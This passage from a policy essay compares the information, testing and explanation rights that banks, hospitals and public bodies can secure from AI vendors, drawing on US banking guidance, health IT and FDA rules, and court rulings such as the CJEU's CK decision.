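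A bank with $2 billion in assets that buys a language model to read loan applications therefore falls outside the guidance for two reasons. It is less clear how the guidance applies to products that combine a language model with a conventional one. If the language model turns an applicant's bank statements into figures and the conventional model scores them, the guidance appears to cover only the scoring, although a mistake in the figures would make the score unreliable. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complained that bankers had to work out AI for themselves. The agencies had at least recognised the gap, and OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

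The OCC went further on 4 November with a second bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The accompanying framework (OCC, 2026) applies mainly to generative AI and agents, and gives examiners sixteen areas to consider, including vendor risk, testing and documentation. Examiners are to give more weight to the consequences of failure than to technical sophistication, so a simple program that can start payments might need stricter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal memos. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists reversibility and explainability among the factors in classifying a use. It adds that a bank may need to adapt its validation if a model's answers vary or its vendor keeps updating it.

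Those concerns are sensible for anyone who has to detect silent change. But the framework sets no expectations for banks, and the OCC does not expect them to assess their own AI with it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). A bank therefore cannot present it to a vendor as binding on both of them, but it can point out that an examiner may ask these questions. This gives the bank some leverage, though less than a requirement would.

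The agencies' draft guidance on suppliers, proposed on 11 September, would relax expectations further. As Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) explains, a bank could accept a supplier that does not allow site visits or cannot share requested information, if other factors make up for it. The draft drops the 2023 guidance's lists of factors to consider when negotiating contracts, which included the right to audit. It also drops the separate category of "critical activities"; banks would instead judge how likely and how large the harm would be. The bank stays liable for what the supplier does on its behalf.

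The change could help new suppliers that have a good product but no long record. It could also help small banks, which may spend their time on cleaning contractors instead of their lending models if they have to collect every document on a list. The draft would let banks rely on a consortium too, which suits pooled testing. But "other factors" could become an excuse. A reasonable test would be whether the bank can still detect each of the six failures. It loses little if a vendor withholds its methods but allows testing and supplies full logs, though a good reputation does not make up for missing logs. The agencies have extended the comment period to 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), so banks can still ask for a sentence to that effect.

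New York has been stricter. In August 2026, Pape reported that the state was holding bank boards responsible for vendors' technology, and that many banks cannot say what software their IT provider runs. To address the risk of a provider withdrawing, the state next wants firms to find out where several critical functions depend on one provider, which its earlier guidance on vendors did not cover, according to Pape (2026), in *New York tells banks to find their single points of failure*. A bank might use three products from three suppliers that all rely on the same developer's model. To find this out, it needs a list of the models in each product, which reveals almost nothing secret.

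Federal rules on equal credit also require a lender to give a rejected applicant the specific main reasons for the refusal, and telling her that she did not reach the required score is not enough. The vendor therefore has to supply reasons with every score. Since a model can produce a plausible reason that had little effect on the result, the lender should be able to change only the fact cited, rerun the application and see whether the score changes.

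### Hospitals

A US hospital's legal right to information from a supplier depends on what the supplier sells. The federal office that certifies health-record software issued a rule, HTI-1, that from January 2025 required developers of certified record systems to show users 31 facts about each predictive model they supplied. These included the model's purpose, the uses to avoid, whether it used race, sex or age, how the developer had checked it for fairness, how it performed in outside tests, and how often the developer would update it.

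The rule required disclosure, but it had gaps. A developer that had never tested a model elsewhere could comply by saying so. The rule covered a health-records company such as Epic for the models it supplied, but not a separate software firm selling a triage assistant, unless that firm's product was certified. The records system only had to include space for such a firm's answers.

In December 2025, the same office proposed removing these "model card" requirements as part of HTI-5, a deregulatory package meant to reduce developers' costs. A hospital would lose little information about local accuracy, which it has to test for itself anyway, but more about unequal errors. A 2024 rule from the US health department requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision tools use characteristics such as race and sex, and to reduce any resulting discrimination. The HTI-1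 list gives hospitals some of the information they need for this. A hospital can protect itself from changes in federal policy by copying the 31 items into its contracts, and it can ask the triage firm for the same information.

In 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One condition is that the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the software. A vendor can therefore avoid FDA review by revealing more to clinicians. An assistant that shows a nurse only "level 4" would have difficulty meeting this condition. The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026 and took a more permissive view of some products, so a hospital should ask the vendor whether it claims the exemption, and on what grounds.

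If the assistant is a medical device, the hospital has some protection from unannounced changes without having to negotiate for it. The manufacturer generally needs new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless the FDA has already approved a plan for making it. But the manufacturer is the software firm, which may not know that the developer has altered the underlying model, so it needs notice from the developer to comply with the law. Hospitals must report deaths connected with a device to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. A confidentiality clause should not discourage them from making these reports.

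Permission to test a model is of little use to a hospital that does not test. Nong and colleagues (*Health Affairs*, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of about 2,400 US hospitals. Around 65% used predictive models, and most of those got them from their health-record vendor. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals that had better finances or built their own models were more likely to test.

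A federal analysis of the 2024 survey gave higher figures, 82% for accuracy and 74% for bias. Hospitals may have improved, but part of the rise could come from counting those that tested only a few of their models. Neither survey shows how good the tests were, so a hospital that ran 50 cases and one that followed 27,000 patients could both answer yes.

These figures are evidence against simply giving every hospital broad rights. Many would gain more from a right to have tests run for them, at the vendor's expense, on cases that a group of hospitals has chosen. A hospital can also ask for a silent trial like Mass General Brigham's, which needs no confidential files. Staff do not see the assistant's ratings during the trial, so a mistake harms nobody.

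### Public bodies

A public body has to justify its decisions to the people they affect. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that the state must give welfare recipients its reasons and a hearing before stopping their benefits. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights obliges the EU's own administration to give reasons for its decisions, and national laws place similar duties on many other authorities. English law imposes no general duty to give reasons, but courts often require them as a matter of fairness. An agency cannot meet any of these duties with a certificate showing that its vendor's model is accurate on average.

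A public agency can lose a court case if a vendor keeps its AI tool's method secret. Police forces in the United States have used Cybercheck, whose vendor claims it can place suspects near a crime scene by analysing public data. According to a 2024 NBC News report, an Ohio judge excluded a Cybercheck analysis from evidence in 2023 after the tool's creator refused to disclose how it worked. The prosecutors could have avoided this by making disclosure to a court a condition of buying the tool.

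A person affected by an automated decision can spend years trying to get an explanation. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check had found her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which supplied the assessment, cited trade secrecy when she asked for the logic behind it. She won in an Austrian court, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, declined to enforce the judgment, and the dispute went to the CJEU.

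In February 2025, the CJEU ruled that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not suffice, but the company might satisfy the duty by telling her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. If the company claimed that the information was a trade secret, it had to show it to the authority or court, which would weigh her right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

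The deployer in that case was a private company, but the same data protection law also binds most public bodies. The ruling supports the table's answer for an unexplained decision, because rerunning the decision with one fact changed produces the kind of explanation the court described, without the weights or the code. The ruling also offers a sensible second step if the vendor still objects, which is a private inspection by a judge.

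Freedom of information laws give the public a limited right of its own. The US act lets anyone request records that a federal agency holds, but it exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court read the exemption broadly, holding that information is confidential if a company normally keeps it private, at least where the government has promised to keep it private too. An agency that accepts a vendor's system prompt under a promise of secrecy may therefore be unable to release it later.

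Vendors sometimes prefer to show an official a document on a screen and leave no copy. This protects the vendor, and the agency learns something, but there may be no record for a citizen to request. An agency can accept this for a routine security test, but it should insist on a copy of the instructions that help decide who receives a benefit.

Public disclosure is much easier when the government owns the program. In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to give Civio, a transparency organisation, the source code of BOSCO, which checks who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. Civio had first requested the code in 2018. BOSCO applies rules that programmers wrote, so a reader of the code can compare them with the law. The code around a language model would reveal much less, and a vendor would have a stronger claim to secrecy than the ministry had. To offer citizens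 something comparable, an agency would have to secure the right to publish its system prompt and test results when it buys the product. US federal agencies can request such material when they buy AI products, but a city or school district has to negotiate for it.

### How the needs differ

| | Banks | Hospitals | Public bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the harm be undone? | Often | Often not | Back payments can restore a benefit, but nothing restores time in detention |
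| Technical capacity | High in large banks, low in small ones | Good clinical records, few AI specialists | Very uneven |
| Supervisor | Examines banks and some suppliers | FDA, if the product is a device | Mostly courts, after a complaint |
| Right to secure first | Reasons for each score, and a list of models | A silent trial, and notice of changes | A full log entry that it may disclose to the person affected |

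How easily a deployer can reverse its mistakes should decide whether it bargains first for rights that work before a decision or after it. A bank that refuses a loan by mistake can usually reconsider if it can find the mistake, so it gains a lot from logs and reasons. A hospital that sends home a woman with a heart attack may have no second chance to treat her, so it should put tests and change notices first, even though her family will later need the log. Public bodies make both kinds of decision. A housing office can correct a rent subsidy next month, while a court that detains someone based on a risk score needs the same safeguards as a hospital and also has to give reasons.

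Deployers with little technical capacity need to know as much about a model as other deployers do, but they need a different kind of inspection right. A large bank with its own validation team can work from raw scores and a description of the training data. Small banks mostly cannot. *What small banks want from their vendors in the age of AI* (Ni, 2026) reports that executives at such banks want regulators to set standards, because they depend on vendors to keep up. A right to appoint a shared expert is more useful to such deployers than a right to receive files.

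A strong supervisor often helps a deployer obtain its own rights rather than making them unnecessary, as DORA helped European financial firms to get extra terms from Microsoft. In the US, federal bank supervisors can examine suppliers directly, but are withdrawing some of the language that banks used in negotiations. State supervisors may partly make up for this loss. They oversee about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has published questions, document requests and risk tiers for AI examinations, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). If an examiner asks a small bank for a model's test results and the bank has none, the bank has a good reason to demand them from the vendor.

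No US agency routinely asks hospitals the same question. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and an industry coalition published voluntary guidance on AI that recommends local testing and monitoring. If the commission made evidence of local testing a condition of accreditation, the hospitals it accredits would have to ask their vendors for permission to test, and a vendor that refused would risk losing most of the US market.
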